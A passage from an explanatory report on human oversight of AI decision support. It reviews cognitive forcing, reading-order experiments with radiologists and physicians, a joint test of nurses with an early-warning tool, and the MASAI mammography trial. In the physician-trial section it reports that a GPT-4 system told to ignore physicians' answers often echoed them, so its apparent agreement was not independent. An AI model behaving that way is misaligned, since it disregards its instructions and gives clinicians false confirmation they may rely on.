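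The National Academies cite other studies in which periods of manual work improved people's engagement and performance and helped them retain skills. They also cite a review by Calhoun, which found that people generally do better when they, rather than the system, decide when to switch between manual and automated work, although there are few studies. Operators who choose when to switch can prepare for it, but they may never switch if they are too busy or, out of complacency, see no need.

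### Sharing the steps of a task

Under intermediate automation, the machine does some steps of a task and the person does others. For example, the machine may list the options and the person may choose one. Endsley and Kiris's 1995 experiment made this look promising, but later results were mixed.

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divided a simulated control task into monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Thirty participants tried different ways of sharing these steps with a computer, which sometimes failed. Automating the last step helped most while the computer worked, but when it failed, people recovered worse if they had not been involved in carrying out the actions.

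Two other results suggest that more human involvement is not always better. When the person and the computer generated options together, performance was significantly worse than when either generated them alone. When the computer selected the option, people had a lighter workload and better situation awareness. Perhaps not having to choose left them more attention for the displays. Onnasch and colleagues, however, later suggested that people have better situation awareness when they make the choice themselves.

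The National Academies concluded that intermediate automation gives people better situation awareness than full automation, but generally not enough to overcome the out-of-the-loop problem. Their committee expected the least harm from AI that helps people understand a situation, and the most harm from AI that completes a whole function, from gathering data to acting on it. Many of today's AI agents work this way.

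### Three ways to make people think first

With many AI tools, the person only has to accept or reject an answer, which can take a single click. Cognitive forcing makes that step more demanding. It was already established in medicine, where doctors use checklists, pause before settling on a diagnosis, or have to rule out an alternative.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this approach with AI advice. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them by giving the reduction in carbohydrate and the similarity in flavour. On a quarter of the questions, it missed the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing another ingredient.

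Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a note when the AI was uncertain. Others used one of three forcing designs: they answered before seeing the advice and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or clicked a button if they wanted it. The table shows how well participants identified the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Advice and explanation with forcing |
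|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing designs reduced overreliance, but on questions the AI got wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. The designs did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer having people answer first over simply delaying the AI's answer.

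Forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong, but by only one point across all questions. People must therefore have done slightly worse when the AI was right. A rough calculation gives about 67% correct instead of 72%. A difference that small could be due to chance, but it is also what we would expect if forcing makes people more reluctant to take any advice, good or bad.

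Users disliked the forcing designs less than summaries of the study suggest. They rated these designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but the drops in trust and willingness to use the system were not statistically significant. Across all the designs, though, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An employer who chooses a design by user satisfaction may therefore choose one that lets more errors through.

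Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing significantly improved the complete decision, including the choice of replacement, only among the half of participants who scored higher on this trait. The same half trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less. For the simpler choice of which ingredient to remove, both halves gained about equally (from 8% to 29% correct in the higher half, and from 9% to 26% in the lower). Forcing may get most people to look again, but finding the right answer also depends on how hard the problem is.

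### Later tests of forcing

Later studies have been less encouraging. *Who Does What?* (2026), a paper on the roles people give language models, notes that some researchers have found that forcing may even make automation bias worse.

De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, gave people only part of the AI's explanation so that they had to work out the rest. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. People can check an answer quickly in both tasks, and Vasconcelos and colleagues would expect a full explanation to help in such cases.

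Language models often produce a plan and a long draft, so asking people to write their own version of everything first is impractical. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) instead tested questions about the AI's plan, with 214 people and five writing tasks. The researchers introduced an error into three of the plans and drafts. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each step, another had to say what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

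People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts and those who answered the "what if" questions accepted the most, but neither group differed significantly from the people who got no questions. Users still found the "what if" questions more helpful. The evidence for looking for assumptions is also inconsistent, because that group gave the most accurate feedback in a simple comparison but the least accurate once the researchers adjusted for differences between tasks and participants.

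### Reading an X-ray before or after the AI

Experts need protection from wrong advice too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for inexperienced radiologists.

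If radiologists record their own reading before seeing the AI's results, the AI cannot influence that reading. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists, who checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's results together with the image. The other eight recorded their findings first, then saw the AI's results and could revise their answers.

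Those who read first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. On the findings with the most reliable answers, they were 66% accurate when the AI was wrong, compared with 62% for those who saw its results from the start. When the AI was right, they were 94% accurate, compared with 96%. Across all findings, those who read first scored 90% and the others 91%, a difference too small to mean much. The AI alone scored 94%.

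The radiologists who read first formed their judgments without the AI's influence, but then hardly used its answers. They changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, including about 5% of those that differed from the AI's. Their final answers still differed from the AI's on 11% of findings. Every answer was either "present" or "absent", so one side was right in each of these cases. Since the AI's accuracy was four percentage points higher than theirs, it must have been right in roughly two-thirds of them.

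Unexpectedly, radiologists who saw the AI's results at once were also more likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they saw something the AI had not flagged. They did so 11% of the time, compared with 6% among those who read first. The AI had little influence on which life-threatening findings they reported. With so few participants, these patterns are only suggestive, but they are a reason to doubt that reading first is always more careful.

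Relying too little on AI can be as much of a problem as relying too much. The *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a randomised study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard. By one measure, the AI read chest X-rays better than 78% of the radiologists, yet its help did not improve their average accuracy because they gave its results too little weight. Requiring people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's could make this problem worse.

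### First and second opinions from a language model

A language model can respond to a doctor's reasoning as well as give its own answer, which might make doctors more willing to change their minds. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the winter of 2024–25 in which 70 US physicians had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. One group saw the AI's answers before giving their own. The other group first answered using ordinary reference sources, then pasted the case and their answers into the system and decided whether to revise them. For both groups, the system could also list where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed, with criticisms of each diagnosis.

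Physicians scored 75% with ordinary sources alone, 82% when they saw the AI's answer after giving their own, and 85% when they saw it first. The AI alone scored 87%. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was large enough to detect only differences of about ten points or more. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the group that saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16).

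Unlike the veterinary radiologists, these physicians often revised their answers. After the second opinion, their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. The criticisms may have helped by giving them reasons to reconsider, which a flag on an X-ray does not. Adding a missing test to a written plan is also easier than admitting to having misread an image.

A physician's initial answer can influence the AI as well as the physician. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had. The AI had been instructed to disregard the physician's answers but did not always do so. A physician might therefore take the AI's agreement as confirmation when it was partly repeating the physician's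 own diagnoses. The software could avoid this by getting the AI's opinion from the case alone before showing it the physician's answers.

The main argument for answering first is that it makes physicians better at rejecting wrong advice. The trial cannot show whether it did, because it measured average performance and did not plant errors in the AI's advice. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, so a new trial would need planted errors even more.

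### Time, irritation and token answers

Answering first can take longer. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, it added 57 seconds per case, a difference that could be due to chance. Without six physicians who had not followed the procedure, it added 92 seconds, which is about half an hour a day for a doctor with 20 such cases. The veterinary radiologists took about as long in either order, but those who read first felt that the AI helped their speed less (2.5 versus 4.2 on a seven-point scale).

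They also found the AI useful on only 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group. The gap was under ten percentage points for the first five images and as much as 30 for the last five, so irritation may grow with use. But nearly all the physicians in Everett's trial said they would use the system in their daily work, whichever order they had tried. They had volunteered for a study of AI, and most probably viewed it favourably.

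People can also easily fake a required answer by entering a guess when they know the AI's answer is coming, much as Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel. This would be hard to detect. In the veterinary study, radiologists had to estimate how likely each finding was, and about three-quarters of the estimates stayed at the default of 0%. Because most findings really were absent, Fogliato and colleagues could not tell considered answers from skipped ones. In Everett's trial, all six physicians who departed from the procedure were in the group that had to answer first, and their departures included pasting in the case without their own answers.

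Leaving out default answers would make skipping more obvious. Employers could also check people's first answers against what later turned out to be true, because people who guess will be right less often. People have more reason to make an effort if somebody looks at those results.

### When forcing is worth the cost

In rough figures from Buçinca and colleagues, forcing raised accuracy by about 19 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right. If people always reacted this way, forcing would lower overall accuracy whenever the AI was wrong less than about one time in five.

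Suppose the AI is wrong 2% of the time. In 1,000 decisions, forcing would prevent about 4 errors and cause about 49 new ones, so it would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did at least about 13 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The loss of 5 points is uncertain, and people might react differently to an AI that is nearly always right. But a rule that made sense for a weak AI can do harm when a much better one replaces it, because there are fewer wrong answers to catch and more right ones to reject.

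Such a difference in harm is realistic for drug doses, for example. Forcing the pharmacist to decide first makes sense there if they can recognise a wrong dose and have time to check. It makes little sense for formatting a document, where mistakes are easy to fix, or when any delay is dangerous. People who cannot judge the matter without the AI gain little from guessing first, unless the aim is for them to learn.

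Buçinca and colleagues suggest forcing people to think about a case only where doing so is likely to improve the decision substantially. Rajpurkar proposes letting AI read the cases it is confident about and leaving the rest to clinicians, who would see the AI's advice only when they are unsure. That would save the most time, but nobody would check the cases the AI read alone, and it can be wrong even when it is confident.

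Asking for a first answer on a random sample of cases would cover some of those too. It could also reveal a sudden fault. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* imagines a heart-screening system that works well for months and then starts to miss murmurs. Doctors who had listened to the patient before seeing its answer would begin to disagree with it more often. Their first answers would also give the hospital a record of how well they work unaided, while every patient still got the AI's help.

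## A joint test of nurses and an AI early-warning tool

A joint test can reveal a fault in an AI before a hospital starts using it. Researchers give people some cases on which the AI does well and others on which it fails, then measure how the people perform with its help. Doctors' first answers can also reveal a fault when they begin to disagree with the AI, but only once the system is in use.

Developers more often test the AI alone. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025) say in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* that testers have focused on the technology's performance and neglected how it fits in with its operators. A speaker at a National Academies workshop made a similar complaint and recommended learning from aerospace, where engineers assess the safety of the whole system.

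### Ten patients and four displays

Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) ran an unusually large joint test at Ohio State University, reported in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*. They tested an early-warning tool, a program that predicts which patients are about to have an emergency, together with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely.

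Every case came with a chart of the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details. There were four conditions:

- the chart alone, with no AI
- the chart with the AI's prediction, a percentage for how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- the chart with the AI's annotations, which highlighted relevant data
- the chart with both the prediction and the annotations

Participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They performed well if they gave high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to those who were not.

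The ten cases covered strong, middling and poor performance by the AI, which ten random cases might not have done. If an AI misleads people about 5% of patients, a random set of ten will contain no such patient about 60% of the time, and a test using that set can't measure how people handle the AI's mistakes.

### What the percentages measure

In AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the researchers reported that nurses performed 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading.

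These percentages express the change in nurses' concern as a share of the gap between their ratings of emergency patients and other patients without AI. They are not error rates. For example, if nurses working alone give emergency patients an average rating of 7 and other patients a 4, the gap is 3 points. A falsely reassuring prediction that lowers their concern for an emergency patient by 3 points is then a change of −100%, and leaves them no more worried about that patient than about a stable one. A drop of 3.6 points would be a change of −120%. A correct prediction that raised their concern from 7 to 8.8 would be an improvement of 60%.

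The most misleading predictions could therefore make an emergency look like a routine case. According to the researchers, nurses who received misleading predictions consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

The algorithm performed poorly on some cases that nurses without AI handled easily. When nurses saw its misleading predictions, they did badly on those cases too. Separate tests of the nurses and the AI would have given a more hopeful picture, since one might have expected the nurses to correct the algorithm's mistakes.

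Adding annotations to the predictions made no significant difference, even though the highlighted data did not always support the prediction. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo says that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed whatever effect the annotations had. Jabbour's heatmaps similarly did little to protect clinicians from a biased model. Annotations without a prediction also helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong, but both effects were smaller than those of predictions.

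The researchers argue that the AI changed how the nurses thought about the patients, and that the nurses could not reliably tell when it was wrong. They argue against the explanation that the nurses were lazy or deliberately left the decision to the AI. However, the four conditions varied the display but not the nurses' reasons to make an effort. In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, a larger reward for correct answers reduced overreliance, so effort may still have played some part here.

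### How an average can hide failures

Most evaluations report a single average, which can hide a result like this one. Suppose nurses working alone misjudge 10% of 1,000 patients, but with an AI they misjudge 4% of the 950 patients it assesses correctly and 40% of the 50 it misleads them about.

| | Patients | Errors without AI | Errors with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 950 | 95 | 38 |
| AI misleading | 50 | 5 | 20 |
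| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 58 |

Errors on the misleading cases have risen fourfold, but a hospital that looked only at total errors would see a 42% drop and might conclude that the tool was safe. If the AI became more accurate, the total would fall further, even if nurses got no better at catching its remaining mistakes.

The fourfold rise is not enough reason to reject the tool either. The tool prevents 57 errors and causes 15, so patients are better off unless the new errors do at least 3.8 times as much harm, on average, as the ones it prevents. That could happen if the tool mainly prevents needless visits to stable patients but sometimes causes nurses to miss a collapse. The hospital needs to know which errors the tool prevents and which it causes before it can decide.

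Separate figures also help a hospital predict what will happen if its patients change. In this example, the AI reduces total errors as long as it misleads nurses about fewer than one patient in six. If it misled them about 20% of patients, errors would rise from 100 to 112. Another hospital, with sicker patients or different monitors, could repeat the calculation with its own share of misleading cases, which it could not do with the average alone.

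The Ohio State figures cannot be used in such a calculation, because they measure changes in nurses' concern, not wrong decisions. A nurse whose concern falls from 9 to 7 may still go to the patient.

### Running a joint test

Morey and Rayo's laboratory has used its method, Joint Activity Testing, since 2020. Their paper *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* describes it as a way to evaluate people and machines together as their task gets harder. Another team could run such a test as follows.

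1. Prepare the versions to compare. Show the AI's output as people would see it at work, and include a version without AI.
2. Collect past cases with known outcomes and run the AI on them. Choose some on which it does well, some on which it is middling and some on which it fails, including both missed emergencies and false alarms.
3. Decide in advance how to score people's judgements. Record how long they take as well, since a tool may gain speed at the cost of accuracy.
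4. Recruit people like those who will use the tool. Vary which cases each person sees with AI, so that an easy set of cases does not flatter one version.
5. For each version, plot people's performance against the difficulty of the case or the quality of the AI's output. The AI does harm wherever the line for people with AI falls below the line for people without it.
6. Accept, reject or change the tool. After a change, test it again on new cases.

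Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* calls the plots in step 5 Joint Performance Graphs. A sudden collapse in the line as cases get harder is a sign of brittleness. The university says testers can use the graphs to predict performance beyond the cases they tried. This is plausible for somewhat harder cases of the same kind, but a graph based on slow changes in heart rate may be little help in predicting what nurses will do when a sensor fails.

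Morey and colleagues conclude from their study that testers must, at a minimum, measure people and AI together and use challenging cases that cover strong, mediocre and poor performance by the AI. In AI Frontiers, they add that testers should consider these levels separately and not average them.

Their third rule is that patching alone does not make a system safer. Developers can fix the failures a test reveals, but every test misses some, and a patch can introduce new ones. The researchers therefore want evaluations to focus on helping people recognise and recover from unexpected failures. The nurse study supports the first two rules better than this one, because it did not compare a patched system with an unpatched one. Repairing a known fault is still worthwhile, and no display in the study enabled nurses to recover from the AI's worst predictions.

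### How far the nurse study generalises

Most participants were undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training. The researchers accounted for clinical experience in their analysis and write that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. But the study included only twelve licensed nurses, too few to show how much experience helps. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions misled very experienced radiologists less often than inexperienced ones. Practising nurses might likewise have resisted the misleading predictions better than students did, though probably not completely.

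The participants also worked from records, so they could not go to the bedside, ask a colleague or wait to see whether the patient got worse. A nurse on a ward might discover the AI's mistake in any of these ways. A wrong rating also harmed no one. But the participants did not have to answer alarms or look after other patients while making their judgments. The radiologists studied by Evans and colleagues missed fewer cancers in a laboratory session than in their normal work, so a test without real consequences does not necessarily underestimate how well people perform.

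The researchers chose some cases because the AI's predictions were misleading, so the average effect over all ten cases should not be treated as a forecast for a hospital. But this choice did not guarantee that the AI would do harm, since the nurses could have ignored the bad predictions, and it did not determine the size of the effect on each case. Bad predictions would be rarer at work, and research on rare targets suggests that nurses would then be less likely to catch each one.

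The small number of patients is a more serious limit. With 462 participants, the study can estimate quite precisely how similar people respond to these ten cases. It provides much less evidence about other patients, because the results for the most misleading predictions must depend on only a few cases. Repeating the test with ten new patients would add more evidence than repeating it with another 450 students.

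The main practical objection to joint tests is cost. The researchers acknowledge that they are slower and more expensive than automated tests of an algorithm, and that they take considerable planning and expertise. Ohio State could recruit so many students partly because their enrolment was connected to a course. Most of the laboratory's earlier projects had only 20 to 30 participants, which would probably be enough to detect effects as large as those in the nurse study. The team is developing a guide to simpler analyses and software for preparing test cases, so that people without much training in statistics can run a test early, while the system is still cheap to change.

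Even a cheap and well-designed joint test measures people's judgements and not what happens to patients, which takes a trial in ordinary care.

### What defence guidance and the National Academies ask for

Armed forces have a similar problem, since an operator may have to act on an AI's output within seconds. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets policy for the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. These tests come late in development, after developmental tests of earlier versions. In a presentation on defence testing, CSIAC (2025) explains that such manuals state what testers must do, while guidebooks describe how to do it.

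The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) advises developers to test early how well people and the machine work together, and whether people's trust matches the system's reliability. Finding problems early avoids expensive rework, which is also why Morey and colleagues want joint tests before a system is nearly finished.

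CSIAC's presentation describes comprehensive testing as "no longer feasible" for many AI systems, so defence testers have to decide which situations matter most. Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) argue in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation* that testers cannot tell from mission outcomes alone where a team of people and machines is vulnerable. An operator may complete a mission only because the AI happened not to fail, much as a nurse may do well on average because most of the AI's predictions are right.

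It is less clear how much joint testing the armed forces do. Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024) say in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI* that people have discussed testing algorithms extensively, but have discussed testing them with their users less.

In a 2022 report advising the US Air Force, the National Academies ask for more than the two minimum requirements. They also want tests at or beyond the limits of what the AI can handle, and practical ways to measure how an AI biases people's decisions. The Ohio State study measures this bias by comparing the same kind of judgement with and without AI. Its cases were difficult for the AI but were still ordinary uses of an early-warning tool. A test beyond the tool's limits might include a disconnected sensor or a kind of patient absent from its training data.

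The National Academies also recommend user tests before each software update, particularly one that changes what the screen shows or how the system behaves. The tests should examine how easily users can anticipate and detect unexpected behaviour, and how quickly developers can correct it. After release, the organisation should keep monitoring people and AI together, because the environment, the users and the software can all change. HFES wants developers to show that people can detect an AI's deficiencies in time.

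A hospital could run a small test with twenty or thirty nurses whenever an update changed the tool's predictions or display, since testing hundreds of participants before every update would be impractical. Each test would need new cases, because nurses might remember the old ones and developers might tune the tool to them. The National Academies said in 2022 that methods for measuring how well people and AI cope with the unexpected were still in their early stages. Joint Activity Testing is one such method, but the nurse study does not show how well its results predict performance after an update.

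The gap is wider for AI agents. The review *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* found thirteen reports on systems that met its criteria for agentic AI, and only two had evaluated nurses and AI in live work. None of the studies it covered tested how accountability or redress works after an AI-related error. An agent that takes several steps before a nurse checks the result would need a longer test than ten separate ratings, because an early mistake can affect every later step.

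### From finding a fault to fixing it

A joint test can show that a red bar misleads nurses, but a designer still has to find something better. The researchers report in AI Frontiers that each of their joint tests revealed significant vulnerabilities, and that organisations used the results to decide whether to accept, reject or invest further in a technology. They give no example of a system that performed better in a second joint test after its developers redesigned it.

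*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025), from the same laboratory, offers fourteen rules of thumb for design, based on a review of 120 articles. Two of them are that signals should not mask each other and that a technology should be no more assertive than it needs to be. Both are reasons to replace the solid red bar with something less dominant, so that nurses notice when the patient's data do not support the prediction.

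Twenty-one practitioners tried the rules in two rounds, and the researchers revised the rules in response. In the second round, thirteen practitioners each rated two technologies on how well they followed the rules. These rounds tested whether designers could use the rules, but not whether people caught more AI errors with a design that followed them. Rayo told the university that a technology that does well on the laboratory's design principles "probably still isn't quite ready" and needs testing with people.

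The National Academies describe two examples from healthcare that come closer. In the first, an AI that detects diabetic eye disease was as accurate as human specialists under controlled conditions but proved unusable in clinics in Thailand. Researchers discovered the obstacles only by studying it there. In the second, a 2021 study by Singer and colleagues found that developers of successful clinical support systems had repeatedly consulted the people who would use them. This suggests that involving users early improves a system, but the study looked only at successful systems, and developers of failed ones may have consulted users too. It also did not measure whether the changes made through these consultations helped people catch the AI's mistakes.

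Qazi's two trials with physicians are perhaps the closest example of researchers finding a fault and then reducing it. Physicians who saw the accuracy signals in the second trial scored higher, probably because of the signals, since the comparison was randomised. But the gain is averaged over cases with and without errors, so it does not on its own show how much better physicians became at rejecting wrong advice.

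## Mammography screening as a trial of the whole workflow

Joint Activity Testing measures people's judgements on selected cases, but a screening programme can also follow its patients for years and find out whose cancer the readers missed. Researchers in Sweden did this in the MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), in which they randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms, or breast X-rays, read with or without AI.

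### How the AI divided the work

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, although very few of the women have cancer and many countries are short of radiologists. Half the women in the MASAI trial got this standard reading. For the other half, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*). One radiologist read the examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, about 7% of the total.

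For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists first read the images without the marks, then switched them on. They could see the risk score from the start, so even their first reading was not independent of the AI. They were told to recall women in the top 1% of scores for further tests, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. A radiologist always made the final decision.

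The researchers wanted to use the bias that AI introduces. They expected radiologists who knew the AI's score to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk examinations and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. The scores sharply separated low-risk from high-risk examinations. In the first 40,000 women whose mammograms were read with AI, radiologists found one cancer in every 14 examinations with a score of 10, and one in about 5,000 with scores of 1 to 7.

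### Cancers found, false alarms and interval cancers

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the screening results for the whole trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) followed with *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a screening that found nothing, either before the next screening or within two years of a woman's last one.

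| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

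With AI, radiologists found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) in 44% fewer readings, with almost the same number of false alarms.

Interval cancers were the trial's main measure. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI workflow as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The ratio between the groups was 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the workflow narrowly passed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents the result as a 12% reduction, but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. So could the difference in interval cancers of the more aggressive types (43 with AI and 59 without).

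Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would otherwise have been found at a later screening or not at all. Early treatment may help women whose cancers would have grown, but it is unnecessary for those whose cancers would never have troubled them. Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. There was no increase in low-grade cancers still confined to the milk ducts, which are among the least likely to become dangerous. Later screening rounds should show more clearly how many women benefited.

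The radiologists used their own judgment about whom to recall. Among the first 40,000 women, the program put 490 in the top-risk group. Radiologists recalled 189 of them, and 136 had cancer. Recalling all 490 would have raised the total number of recalls by about 35%.

### Skill, faults and other settings

MASAI enrolled women for only 20 months, too short to show how years of reading with AI affect radiologists' unaided skill. The 16 radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide whether to read with AI, so they kept practising without it. Radiologists at a hospital that used AI for every mammogram would not get that practice. Because the same radiologists read for both groups, any loss of unaided skill would have exaggerated the AI's benefit, as it might have done in the colonoscopy trials.

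The AI's benefit seemed to grow during the trial. It was associated with 20% more detected cancers in the first 80,000 women and 29% more in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists got used to the program and perhaps trusted it more as they saw its warnings confirmed, though chance could also explain the change. Growing trust helps while the program works, but it can also lead to complacency. Lång and colleagues warn that evidence of AI's safety could lead to overreliance.

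The trial also did not test an unusual failure. The program gave no score for 368 examinations (0.7%), and these went to standard reading. Bainbridge recommended that automation fail in this obvious way. A faulty update that gave low scores to women with cancer would be harder to notice, because each of their mammograms would go to only one radiologist, whom the low score had led to expect no cancer.

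All the reading took place at one Swedish centre, with mostly experienced radiologists, one AI program and one make of mammography machine. The trial tested the workflow as a whole, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the scores, the marks or the second reader. Hernström and colleagues cite two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, in which adding AI to the reading process raised detection by only 4% to 5%. They suggest that the difference may come from the software or from how MASAI gave radiologists the AI's information during reading.

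Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes how American clinics widely adopted an older generation of computer-aided detection for mammography, and insurers paid for it, before studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the expected benefit. MASAI is much better evidence than those clinics had when they bought their systems.

### Radiologists misled by wrong advice

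The same kind of reader does badly when researchers select cases that the AI gets wrong. In the experiment described earlier, from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists. Moderately experienced radiologists did almost as badly as inexperienced ones, rating 81% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 25% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely to accept a suggestion that overstated how suspicious a mammogram was.

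Diagnostic Imaging notes that Dratsch and colleagues did not have anyone rate the mammograms without AI. Some of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may therefore have been harder. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared readings with and without AI, using the real mistakes of a commercial program. Ten readers from Britain's screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and then again six weeks later with the AI. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed that their gaze also settled on slightly fewer points per second in these cases.

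The AI's false alarms did not cause similar harm. For 14 healthy women whom the AI had flagged, readers correctly gave the all-clear 21% of the time when working alone and 39% of the time with the AI. In one example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the program's marks had scores of only 10% and 35%, which may have reassured readers who would otherwise have been suspicious. The study was a small pilot, and readers always used the AI on their second reading, so practice may have affected the results. However, practice should have improved detection, and detection fell with the AI.

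These results are compatible with MASAI because the cancers that the AI missed were a small part of the workload in that trial. Suppose that 1,000 women with cancer attend screening, and the AI gives 850 of them a high score. Without AI, radiologists find 640 of those 850 cancers and 100 of the other 150. With AI, they find 760 of the 850 and 50 of the 150. Detection rises from 74% to 81%, about as much as in MASAI, even though the radiologists miss 100 of the cancers that the AI scored low, up from 50.

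The numbers in this example are invented. Nobody yet knows the real ones, because the researchers did not run the AI on the mammograms of women in the standard group. They planned to store the trial's mammograms to test updated programs on them. Scoring the standard group's images with the original program would show whether radiologists without AI found more of the cancers that the program scores low.

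### The case for removing the person

If the AI makes experienced readers miss cancers they would have found alone, and they also reject some of its correct advice, it might be better to let the AI decide. Many of the problems this report covers would then disappear, because the readers would no longer be supervising the AI.

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

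The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an earlier study, which used an equally accurate AI for both.

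| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

The experiments suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a human check becomes less valuable as AI improves, and the case for removing the person is stronger than the experiments indicate, because they predate today's models.

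The type of task also mattered. Combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations on tasks where people chose between set options and gained 0.19 on tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, although that gain on its own could be due to chance. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, so the meta-analysis provides little evidence on better ways of dividing the work. Results varied greatly between experiments.

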